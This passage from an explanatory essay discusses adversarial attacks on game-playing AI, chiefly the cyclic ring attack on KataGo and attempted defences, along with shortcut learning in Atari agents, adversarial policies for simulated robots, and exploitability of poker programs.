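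Other people have used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) reports that the Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrated it in a video. People can carry out the plan on different boards and against different programs, so the mistake must concern a whole class of positions, rather than one fixed sequence of moves that KataGo happens to answer badly.

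### The adversary loses to a beginner

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, won both of his games against the adversary that beats KataGo, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also won two games against the earlier adversary, which gets KataGo to pass, by more than 250 points each.

Two games are little evidence, but Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. It played over 2,300 games against the public and was ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the attack transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo.

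The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the adversary. Game theorists call a loop like this, or the one in rock-paper-scissors, non-transitive. It couldn't occur if strength were a single quantity, because each winner would then be stronger than the player it beat.

Elo ratings show how badly that assumption fails here. If a player wins a share p of its games, its rating should exceed its opponent's by

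d = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The adversary scored 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points. KataGo is rated roughly 4,500 at 512 visits and higher at 4,096, so the adversary's rating should be at least 5,100. The best human player, rated 3,845, should beat the adversary about once in 1,600 games, but a novice beat it in both of two attempts.

The loop therefore shows that the adversary did not win by playing better Go. It also puts a number on KataGo's exploitability. Perfect play by both sides would give the adversary an expected score of ½, and at 4,096 visits it scored 0.973, so KataGo's exploitability there is at least

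0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473,

and the maximum is 0.5. At ten million visits the same calculation gives 0.22.

A weak program can also beat the adversary. As the adversary improved against strong versions of KataGo, it began to lose more often to a very early version. The expert who studied the games did not think the early version detected the traps. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of those moves happened to save its stones.

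### Scoring rules, access and rare positions

Some Go players dismissed the first version of the research because the passing exploit works only under computer scoring. Two human players would have agreed that the adversary's stray stones were dead, removed them and given KataGo the win. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others, that its network receives the rules as an input, and that they had turned off the settings that make it play more like a human.

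This reply is correct, but the players were right that the exploit reveals little about how well KataGo understands Go. Either a rule about passing or a small amount of search removes it. The cyclic attack makes KataGo lose a huge group, which is disastrous under any rules, so it does not depend on a scoring technicality. It wins about equally often whether or not KataGo has the passing rule (95.7% and 97.3% at 4,096 visits).

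The attackers' access to KataGo is a more serious issue. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the post's author compared the attack to chess players preparing with computers, since we still say that the player won. A commenter replied that someone who could query a simulation of Magnus Carlsen millions of times might also find a way to beat him, but that their claim to the credit would be doubtful.

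People might have similar weaknesses. Nobody has had the kind of access to a professional player that researchers had to the program's network, so a human equivalent of the cyclic attack could exist undiscovered. But Pelrine did not need access to JBXKata005's network, and he could win repeatedly with the same plan because the program, unlike a professional, did not learn between games.

Such rings also rarely arise in normal play. Wu estimates that large ones that are not otherwise safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost every such game, its average score would fall by at most 0.001, equivalent to less than one Elo point between equal players. People who use the program to analyse ordinary games therefore have little reason to care about the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited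 it before.

Large rings are rare, but an opponent can create one on purpose, as Pelrine did in all 15 of his games against JBXKata005. Their rarity also makes the attack more informative about generalization, because they are unfamiliar to people as well. Someone who has played for a few months has probably never had to defend one, but knows that a group dies when it runs out of liberties and can count the ones that remain. KataGo had played tens of millions of games and still misjudged whether the ring was in danger. The evidence for the human side of this comparison is mostly one expert's judgement, because nobody has measured how many of these positions beginners can solve.

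### Is "superhuman" still the right word?

Since the cyclic attack, Go programs are no longer the "entity that cannot be defeated" that Lee Sedol described, and the people who study them now describe them in more qualified terms. Adam Gleave, who led the research with Tony Wang, now prefers "typically superhuman", according to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a reprint of a 2024 news story. In the same story, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

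The LessWrong post concludes that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong human players can beat the best programs. One commenter called this misleading because a computer had found the strategy and people only carried it out. The post originally said that Go was no longer "solved", but its author changed the wording after readers objected. A game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go on a full-sized board.

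Much of this disagreement comes from using "superhuman" to mean different things. KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it would win a tournament against the best professionals playing as they normally do, but not in the sense that no person can beat it regularly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes another standard, "human robust", for a program that nobody can lead into a losing blunder that a human would avoid. Such a program could still lose to people sometimes, as long as its mistakes were ones that people also make.

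It is fair to call KataGo "superhuman" as a program that helps people study their games, because average strength is the appropriate standard for that role. The word is too strong for a program that faces opponents who can look for its weaknesses. Wu has trained later versions of KataGo on ring positions, but newly trained adversaries still beat them with variations of the cyclic attack.

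## Why did millions of games leave this weakness in place?

KataGo had played tens of millions of games before researchers found its weakness. Three main explanations have been offered for why it did not learn to protect a ring from those games. Self-play may have produced too few rings. KataGo's only opponent, a copy of itself, may never have tried to capture them. Or its type of neural network may be badly suited to counting a ring's liberties. Each explanation suggests a remedy, and researchers have tried all three.

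### Too few examples

If a pattern arises in one ordinary game in a million, ten million games of self-play contain about ten examples. The totals on KataGo's training website work out to about 50 recorded positions per game, so those ten games supply at most 500 of the 500 million positions in the training data.

Training does little to correct an error in so few positions. AlphaGo Zero's method penalizes the squared difference between the forecast v and the result z. If the network is certain of winning (v = +1) in all 500 positions and loses every time (z = −1), the penalty is 4 in each of them. Their contribution to the average penalty is

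4 × 500 / 500,000,000 = 0.000004.

If a change to the network fixed this error but made ordinary forecasts worse by more than that amount, the average penalty would rise, and training would tend to undo the change.

If an opponent can force the pattern in every game, ten games against that opponent contain as many examples of it as ten million games of self-play.

Rings may be less rare than this. Wu estimates that large unsafe rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, which could still mean up to 10,000 in ten million. But Wu has also pointed out that there are many kinds. A ring may be large or small and may or may not have an eye, the group inside it may be alive or dead, and other groups may be racing against it. If there were ten such features with two possibilities each, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of ring, and 10,000 games would include only about ten examples of each.

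If a shortage of examples were the whole problem, adding more should solve it. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games (8,000 in every ten million) from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. He added more positions as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. After two months, he reported that the network's forecasts had changed dramatically in many ring positions. He inferred that such positions had made up a much smaller share of ordinary self-play.

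The original adversary stopped winning against the new networks. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against one of them, it won 47% of games. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks that had received more than twice as much of this extra training.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
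| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

Wu added positions from both December 2023 attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. The next adversary still won more than half its games against the May 2024 network by building a larger, longer ring.

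People can use the new attacks too. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how Pelrine learned them from the adversaries' games. He needed over 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the first new cyclic attack. With the bigger ring, he failed only twice before beating the same network at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

The gift attack depends on superko instead of a ring. Superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. KataGo plays a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but superko forbids it here because it would repeat an earlier position. The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye for a group that should have died.

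KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. But Wu examined the network's output in these positions and found that its predictions did not depend on which version of the rule was in force. He notes that similar shapes arise fairly often in ordinary games, where the gift is harmless because the stones were played in a different order. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is safe and wrongly applied this to the rare exceptions.

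Search compensates for this weakness more easily than for the cyclic one, because the disaster is only two or three moves away. Pelrine's gift attack worked when KataGo played without search, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, which is still a superhuman setting, using only 6% as much computation as KataGo's training.

### When extra examples work

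Adding examples has worked better for narrower problems. Go programs used to misplay a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger, and KataGo's developers corrected this with specially constructed positions. Tseng and colleagues later trained their own program without those positions. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, the program lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying that opening. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the opening.

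Wu gives another example in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A famous Go problem from the early 1700s contains a huge group that the opponent could capture immediately but must not capture too soon. Ordinary KataGo misjudges the position badly because such groups almost never occur in normal games. Wu trained a version that started every game from this position, and within a week it found promising moves he had not seen in earlier human analysis.

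So KataGo's method can learn strange positions if it gets enough examples of them, but it generalizes poorly from one kind of ring to another. In the same interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that there are too many combinations of features to cover them all. People, he says, can often understand the key idea after a few examples.

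### Only one opponent

Self-play could cause a shortage of examples. Surrounding a ring takes many moves, which are wasted if the ring is safe. When KataGo plays a copy of itself, both rate the ring as safe, so the copy is unlikely to try to capture it and the mistake is rarely punished. More varied opponents might include some that do punish it.

Tseng and colleagues tested this with nine rounds of attack and defence, starting with the undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill. The 18% was a far larger share than the few tenths of a percent in KataGo's official training.

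In each round of the defence, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, although it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary plays very weak Go. But the adversary trained against the final version won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Training this adversary took 26% as much computation as training the final KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It started from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before that adversary had discovered the cyclic attack, but it still found another form of the attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the final KataGo's computation.

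Forgetting does not explain these failures. A program that forgets might learn to avoid rings in one corner, forget this while learning to avoid them in another, and keep repeating the cycle. But with at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round.

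The adversaries differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these differences subtle and have about the same difficulty defending against each version. But each version was a largely new problem for KataGo.

The experiment's nine rounds gave KataGo little variety, because each adversary began as a copy of the previous one and all nine attacked a ring. More variety would have required even more computation, and training the adversaries already took 18 times as much as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying methods that maintain a population of strategies, or DeepNash, which approximates unbeatable play in the board game Stratego. A wide enough range of opponents might still remove the weakness.

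### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu suggested that the weakness comes from how the network counts a group's liberties. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer updates every point on the board mainly from the points next to it, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. In Wu's explanation, each stone adds its own liberties to the total arriving from one side and passes the result to the next stone. This would give the right answer for a line of stones or a branching group, but not for a ring.

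For example, suppose eight stones, lettered A to H clockwise from the top left corner, surround one empty point. Enemy stones occupy every point around the outside except one next to A and one next to E, which is in the opposite corner. For simplicity, we count only these outside liberties, so the correct answer is two.

At each step, every stone passes on its totals in both directions. Stone C, in the top right corner, has no outside liberties, so it adds together the totals from its two neighbours. The liberties at A and E each enter C's total after two steps by the short route and after six by the long route. On each route, they enter it again every eight steps.

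| Steps | C's count in the full ring | C's count if an enemy stone replaces G |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 14 | 8 | 2 |

The count stays correct in the broken ring because the totals stop at the ends of the line, but in the full ring the same two liberties are counted again and again, so the group appears to be in less and less danger.

To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Programmers sometimes make the same mistake when they write code to explore a set of connected points and forget to mark the ones already visited. The code then works on branching structures but fails on loops.

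Real networks probably have no trouble with a ring of eight stones. Wu notes that small rings around a single eye are extremely common in Go, and that a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. He expects the problem to arise in large rings. Double counting can begin once information has travelled halfway round the ring, which takes 20 steps in a ring of 40 stones. A network with dozens of layers is deep enough for this to happen.

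The best evidence for this explanation comes from positions that Wu edited. When he broke the ring but kept the other important features, including the surrounded group inside, KataGo's misjudgment usually disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the inside or the outside. One critic had objected that KataGo can solve simpler problems in which groups have liberties inside them, so miscounting could not fully explain the misjudgment. Wu replied that this supports his view, because it shows that the ring itself causes the error.

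The edited positions show that rings matter, but not what the network calculates. Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea, but said the details might be wrong. The network could also be counting eyes more than once. The Alignment Forum page *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* includes an argument that this would have a stronger effect than overcounting liberties. A group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and its enemies are safe, but a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive, whatever surrounds it. Counting one eye twice could therefore make the network almost certain that a doomed ring is safe, which would fit KataGo's forecasts of over 99% shortly before it loses the ring.

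In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes another rule of thumb that fails on rings. Players call an eye false if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it in. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But a group that loops back on itself can live with two eyes that look false, a shape called the two-headed dragon. People also often get this wrong at first, but usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

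### Changing the network

If convolution causes the weakness, a network without it should be safe. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other point in a single layer, so a count doesn't have to pass from stone to stone. Before anyone had tried a transformer in a strong self-play program, Wu said he did not know whether it would do better.

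Tseng and colleagues built such a program with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, and trained it entirely on self-play games. With 32,768 visits per move, it played at about the level of the best professionals. It won two of its three games against professionals, including the rematch with Li.

The original adversary, which loses to beginners, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits with no further training. An adversary trained against the transformer won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting with a cyclic attack. The transformer misjudged rings even on a smaller 11-by-11 board.

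Tseng and colleagues show that a network can have this weakness without convolution, and they conclude that convolution is not the cause. Their result doesn't show that convolution is harmless, since a transformer can also learn to pass numbers between neighbouring stones, even though it doesn't have to. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks has done better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared two ten-block networks, one fully convolutional and one with three transformer blocks. Both played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

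This comparison shows less about robustness than the difference suggests, because the researchers did not train the adversary further against the mixed network. KataGo's own defence also looked successful until someone trained the adversary further against it.

The mixed network's predictions about rings were also still poor. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict who would own the ring's points at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed network. Always answering 0, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network therefore strongly favored the wrong player much of the time, while the mixed network was on average no better than a constant answer of 0.

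To save computation, Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The convolutional network still misjudged rings, which suggests that the weakness can arise without self-play. Large rings are rare in human games too. However, these small networks were much weaker than KataGo, so some of their losses may have come from ordinary mistakes.

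### A wrong rule that nearly always works

The best explanation for these results is that the network learned a rule that gives the right answer in nearly all of its training positions. The remaining errors were too rare for training to replace that rule with the correct one. The network's design may affect which wrong rule it learns, and self-play may keep exceptions to the rule rare, but neither has to be the sole cause.

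This would also explain why the defences fail as they do. When training includes a few thousand examples of one kind of ring, the network can reduce its errors by learning a new method of counting that works for all groups, or by keeping the old method and learning to recognize that kind of ring as an exception. The second is probably the smaller change. It would stop the attack that supplied the examples, but a longer ring or a different group inside it could still fall outside the exception. We would expect this if skill depends on coverage, at least for this part of the game.

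Some commentators relate this weakness to a hypothesis in AI safety that very different learners will arrive at the same natural concepts, because those concepts reflect the real structure of the world. Liberties are among the most natural concepts in Go, since the rules of capture depend on them. KataGo seems to have learned something that matches this concept in almost every position but fails when an opponent looks for exceptions. Tseng and colleagues similarly write that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn.

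Wu replied that there are two simple concepts here: the number of different empty points next to a group, and the running total that stones pass along. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second is easier to compute because it needs less memory. Ordinary games contain very little data that could distinguish them. If so, the network learned a simple concept, but not the one people use. People can learn from the rules which one is right, whereas KataGo's network has to infer it from results.

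The nine rounds of training did make KataGo much harder to attack when it used a lot of search. The separate adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and it had stopped improving after the equivalent of 1,401 days on one graphics processor. Against the undefended network, the original adversary won 97% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computation it takes to train a winning adversary, and by that measure this is real progress. But the other adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so search was not a reliable defence either.

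Defending against any single attack also takes little computation once the attack is known. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. They suggest that researchers could get there by finding new attacks with less computation or by getting the network to learn more from each one. A program could also keep learning while it plays, so that an opponent could not repeat the same trick indefinitely.

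KataGo has changed since those tests. Its public training run had produced over 95 million games by 2026. Version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, added experimental support for training transformers, and the project released strong transformer networks later that year. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new design misreads complicated fights less often and runs at about the same speed, but it does not mention rings. The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how the 2026 networks would fare against an adversary trained to beat them.

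## Do other game-playing agents break in similar ways?

The cyclic attack works in one game, when an opponent deliberately exploits the agent. Researchers have also looked for weaknesses in agents that play video games, simulated sports and poker. Some changed the game after training, which shows how well a skill carries over to a new version. Others trained an opponent to beat the agent, which gives an idea of its worst-case performance. An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

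### Easier versions of Atari games

Lake and colleagues expected AlphaGo to need retraining for many variants of Go, but did not test this. The closest to a direct test uses Atari video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues took agents trained on the original games and tested them on altered versions, most of which should be no harder for a person. In one version the enemies are gone, and in another the traffic has stopped. An agent that fails at an easier version probably never learned the skill that the game seems to require, because added difficulty can't explain the failure.

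The agents had trained for 200 million frames, which is about 926 hours of play at the Atari's 60 frames a second. The people in the study practised for 10 to 15 minutes, so the agents had 3,700 to 5,600 times as much practice. Before moving on to the altered version, people played the original game for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores. If those minutes also count as practice, the agents had about 2,000 times as much.

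The researchers recruited 160 people online and kept the results of 128, although the number appears as 134 elsewhere in the paper. Each person played only one of 15 games, so each game's human result comes from eight or nine people and is rough.

Pong shows most clearly what can go wrong. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, up to 21. The opponent follows a simple rule of moving its paddle toward the ball's height, so the two heights are nearly always close. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that agents learn to read the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. The paddle's position is a shortcut, meaning a cue that gives right answers in training but isn't what the task is about.

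To break the link, Blüml and colleagues edited the console's memory so that the opponent's paddle stood still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. This does not make the ball any harder to hit, but five of the six types of agent went from winning by 5 to 20 points to losing by 13 to 18. A common way to inspect such agents is to highlight the parts of the image that influence their choices. In Pong, this method highlights the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, so it does not reveal the problem.

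### Results by game

The table shows typical scores on the original and altered games for two types of agent, PPO and IMPALA, each named after its learning method.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
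| Kangaroo | No enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes are lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Freeway | All cars are stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Space Invaders | Shields are three pixels to the right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

In Kangaroo, the player climbs towards a lost joey while monkeys attack and throw coconuts. When the monkeys and coconuts were removed, no type of agent averaged more than 81 points, down from thousands. The agents had probably learned to earn points by punching monkeys instead of by climbing. Scores can also fall after changes that most people would not notice. In Space Invaders, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 when the shields moved by one pixel, and to 475 when they moved by three.

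When the rules or appearance of the games changed, people's scores rose in 13 of the 15. Of the six types of agent that learned from the screen image, IMPALA handled the changes best, but its raw score still fell by more than half in nine games. We would expect such drops if an agent's skill depends on how much its training covered.

Other results are more favourable to the agents. The researchers chose the 15 versions for the human study from those on which most agents had done badly. In the full set of 32 altered versions, IMPALA lost more than half its score in 15. Agents sometimes benefit from an easier game: in Star Gunner, a shooting game, IMPALA scored five times as much when the flying enemies stood still. Its average over the altered games stayed above the level of expert human players, but that average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so it can exclude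 complete failures such as Kangaroo.

People also got worse at Ms. Pac-Man. A new maze is not obviously easier than the old one, and someone who has spent half an hour learning one route has to find another.

Agents that received a description of the objects on the screen, instead of the raw image, lost less performance. One type, SCoBots, lost about 20% overall. Another type received only the objects' positions, so it could not have learned a shortcut based on colour. It scored 256 in Breakout with a red paddle and ball, compared with 259 in the original game. But its score fell from 1,192 to zero in a version of Bank Heist with two police cars. Blüml and colleagues conclude that object descriptions help mainly with changes in appearance, and much less with changes in how the game behaves.

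They also suggest that an agent's network design matters more than its learning method, because IMPALA used a more elaborate network than the others. But their appendix describes the PPO agents as using the same style of network, which weakens this argument.

### Is it fair to test an agent that cannot learn?

The researchers switched off the agents' learning during the test, while people could adapt for 15 minutes. The agents also had almost no memory, because each decision depended only on the last four images, which cover about a quarter of a second. So an agent could not notice that the opposing paddle had become unreliable and start watching the ball, as a person might after missing once or twice.

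This objection is right that the human scores combine how well earlier learning carried over with how fast people learned the rest. Scoring only each person's first attempt at the altered game would come closer to measuring the carry-over alone.

It is less likely that the agents would have caught up if they had kept learning. Fifteen minutes of play is 54,000 frames, or 0.027% of their training. In Tsividis and colleagues' simple video games, a similar type of agent was usually more than 100 times less efficient than people. Agents that learn from a few hours of play might adapt faster. But the dispute between coverage and understanding is about what training has already taught an agent, and a frozen agent's score does show that. How fast the agent could learn the new version is a question of sample efficiency.

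The order of play may have inflated people's results more, because everyone played the altered game last, after about half an hour of practice. Some of the improvement in those 13 games may have come from practice alone. A control group that kept playing the original game would have shown how much.

People and agents also started from different levels. Removing the enemies from a shooting game helps a beginner stay alive, but it also removes targets that an expert would have scored from. We should therefore expect some decline from any strong player in Seaquest, a submarine game. The difference in starting level can't explain why agents fail in Boxing when the player changes colour, or why they score nothing in Kangaroo.

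The Atari researchers defined a simplification as a change that does not make people play worse. Dubey and colleagues instead removed cues that people depend on, and people became up to 11 times slower. So although the Atari results show that agents rely on features of a game that people can ignore, people may rely on other features that agents don't need.

### Opponents trained to win

Unlike an altered game, a hostile opponent can search for whatever makes one particular agent fail. Before the attack on KataGo, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this on simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner and the other robots had each trained by self-play against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps.

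The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker to beat it. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores. The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its reported position with a constant. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the new blocker, but against the ordinary blocker it lost 78% of games instead of 47%. Seeing the blocker therefore helped the runner in normal games, but it also let an opponent make the runner fall. Seeing the opposing paddle in Pong likewise helps an agent only as long as the opponent behaves normally.

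Strange behaviour was usually not enough to beat these robots. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the runner and in sumo wrestling, although they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. So most of the agents could cope with behaviour unlike anything in their training, as long as nobody had chosen it to defeat them. This is direct evidence that an agent that loses catastrophically to a trained adversary does not necessarily perform poorly in unfamiliar situations generally.

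The attack also had limits. In sumo, where lying down loses immediately, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It did far worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints. The researchers think this is because the adversary then controls fewer of the numbers in its victim's input.

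Training the runner further against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a blocker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the original had, using a different method: it lay down where the runner would trip over it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign, because the defence had forced the adversary to interfere physically instead of just confusing the runner. KataGo's later defences were less encouraging, since new adversaries could still use variations of the ring.

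These victims were also frozen. The researchers argue that this makes the test a realistic measure of security, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a system and then stop training it so that it can't acquire new faults. An attacker can therefore expect to face the same system repeatedly.

In Go, Timbers and colleagues found that the stronger of two programs can be easier to exploit. They trained two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. One won about 77% of games against the other, a lead of 207 Elo points. But when they trained a separate attacker against each version, the attacker won about 40% of games against the stronger one and 20% against the weaker. Choosing between the two by their head-to-head results would therefore have meant choosing the more exploitable one.

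Those figures understated the problem. When the researchers trained the attacker against an AlphaZero that barely searched at first, and gradually raised AlphaZero's search to 800 simulations per move, the attack won around 90% of games. A failed attack may therefore show only that the attacker was trained the wrong way.

### What people found without training an adversary

People have found weaknesses in game programs by ordinary play. In 2017, OpenAI's program for one-against-one matches in Dota 2 beat leading professionals. Other players then beat it by luring its troops into a long chase around the map until its tower fell. Its successor for full teams, OpenAI Five, was much harder to beat. After it defeated the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it online for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42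 times, so at least one team beat it more than once. The public had little time to study it, and its high win rate is weak evidence of how it would have done against a trained adversary.

Chess players developed anti-computer tactics long before programs learned by self-play. In 1978, the chess master David Levy won a match against the program Chess 4.7 by playing quiet waiting moves, because the program calculated short sequences well but planned badly. Thirty years later, Hikaru Nakamura beat the much stronger program Rybka in a fast game by locking the pawns together and waiting. Rybka gave up pieces to avoid a draw in a position it wrongly evaluated as winning.

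Programmers wrote these chess programs' rules for judging positions largely by hand, so systems that learn from millions of games are not the only ones with blind spots that people can exploit. Any rule that works in most positions can have exceptions, whether a program learned it or a person wrote it. Deeper search and better evaluation have since removed the weaknesses that these players used, and no known plan of this kind reliably beats today's best chess programs.

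### Poker and the limits of exploitability

Poker programs show why we can't infer understanding directly from exploitability. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and may bet any amount up to all their chips. In each hand, one player must put in a fixed bet, called the big blind, and the other must put in half as much. The players swap these roles after every hand, so someone who always folds loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand.

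Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested leading programs with a simple attacker. It keeps a probability b(h) for each of the 1,326 hands that the program could hold. After the program takes an action a, the attacker updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new b(h) ∝ old b(h) · σ(h, a).

Here σ(h, a) is the probability that the program takes action a with hand h. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally likely, and the program bets with 90% of strong hands and 30% of weak ones. After a bet, the probability that the hand is strong is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

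The attacker then looks one action ahead. If its chance of winning is w, the pot contains P chips and it must add k to stay in, calling is worth

U = w · P − (1 − w) · k,

while folding is worth zero. With a 40% chance of winning, a pot of 10 and 5 chips to pay, calling is worth 1 chip. The attacker evaluates several sizes of bet in a similar way, allowing for the chance that the program folds.

Every poker program tested was more exploitable than a strategy of folding every hand. Slumbot, which came second in the 2016 computer poker competition, lost about four big blinds per hand to the most successful version of the attack, according to Timbers and colleagues. In ordinary matches, the three best programs had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other.

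A player who always folds understands nothing about poker, yet is harder to exploit than Slumbot, so to judge what a player understands we have to look at the kind of mistakes it makes. The poker programs' developers made the game small enough to solve by grouping similar hands together and working out one strategy for each group. During a match, the program finds the group that contains its cards and plays the stored strategy. This method is close to Chollet's lookup table, and Lisý and Bowling attribute much more of the programs' exploitability to the grouping of cards than to the limited choice of bets.

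The attacker did need to know the program's exact probabilities for every hand, which a human opponent would not have known. So people might take a long time to find the same weakness, or never find it.

### Training for the worst case

Some poker programs are nearly unexploitable. Their training repeatedly adjusts each decision towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds, and averages the strategies over all rounds. As in fictitious play, the average approaches a Nash equilibrium.

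Cepheus, completed in 2015, essentially solved limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Lisý and Bowling report that the computation took over 900 processor-years and that the finished strategy fills 11 terabytes. Its exploitability, or average loss to the best possible opponent, is about 0.001 big blinds per hand. Researchers could compute this worst case exactly, without training an attacker, because limit hold'em has only about 10^14 decision points. The no-limit game has more than 10^160, too many for the same approach.

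Cepheus is almost unbeatable because it has a stored strategy for every situation in the game. If the rules allowed a new bet size, it would have no strategy for the situations that followed. An agent can therefore be robust against hostile opponents and still fail when the rules change.

DeepStack, a later program for no-limit hold'em, works out a new strategy for each situation as it arises. Lisý and Bowling's method of attack lost money against it. This is encouraging, but the method's results depend heavily on its settings. Timbers and colleagues cite a case in which, against the same fixed strategy, the method lost 0.867 big blinds per hand with one set of allowed bets and won 0.046 with another.

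DeepNash uses a related approach to play Stratego, in which players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces. It trained on about 5.5 billion games against itself, over a thousand times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games against strong players on an online platform. Those games show that it plays well on average, but they may be too few to reveal a weakness like KataGo's, which adversaries needed far more games to find.

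DeepMind addressed the problem of weak opponents more directly with AlphaStar's league. Only three of the 12 agents that trained together were meant to become strong players, one for each of the three races in StarCraft II. The other nine existed only to expose mistakes. Three of them trained to beat the strong players, and six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The strong players more often faced the opponents they had the most trouble beating, including old versions, so they lost games if they forgot how to beat an earlier strategy. Training the league took 44 days on 384 specialized chips.

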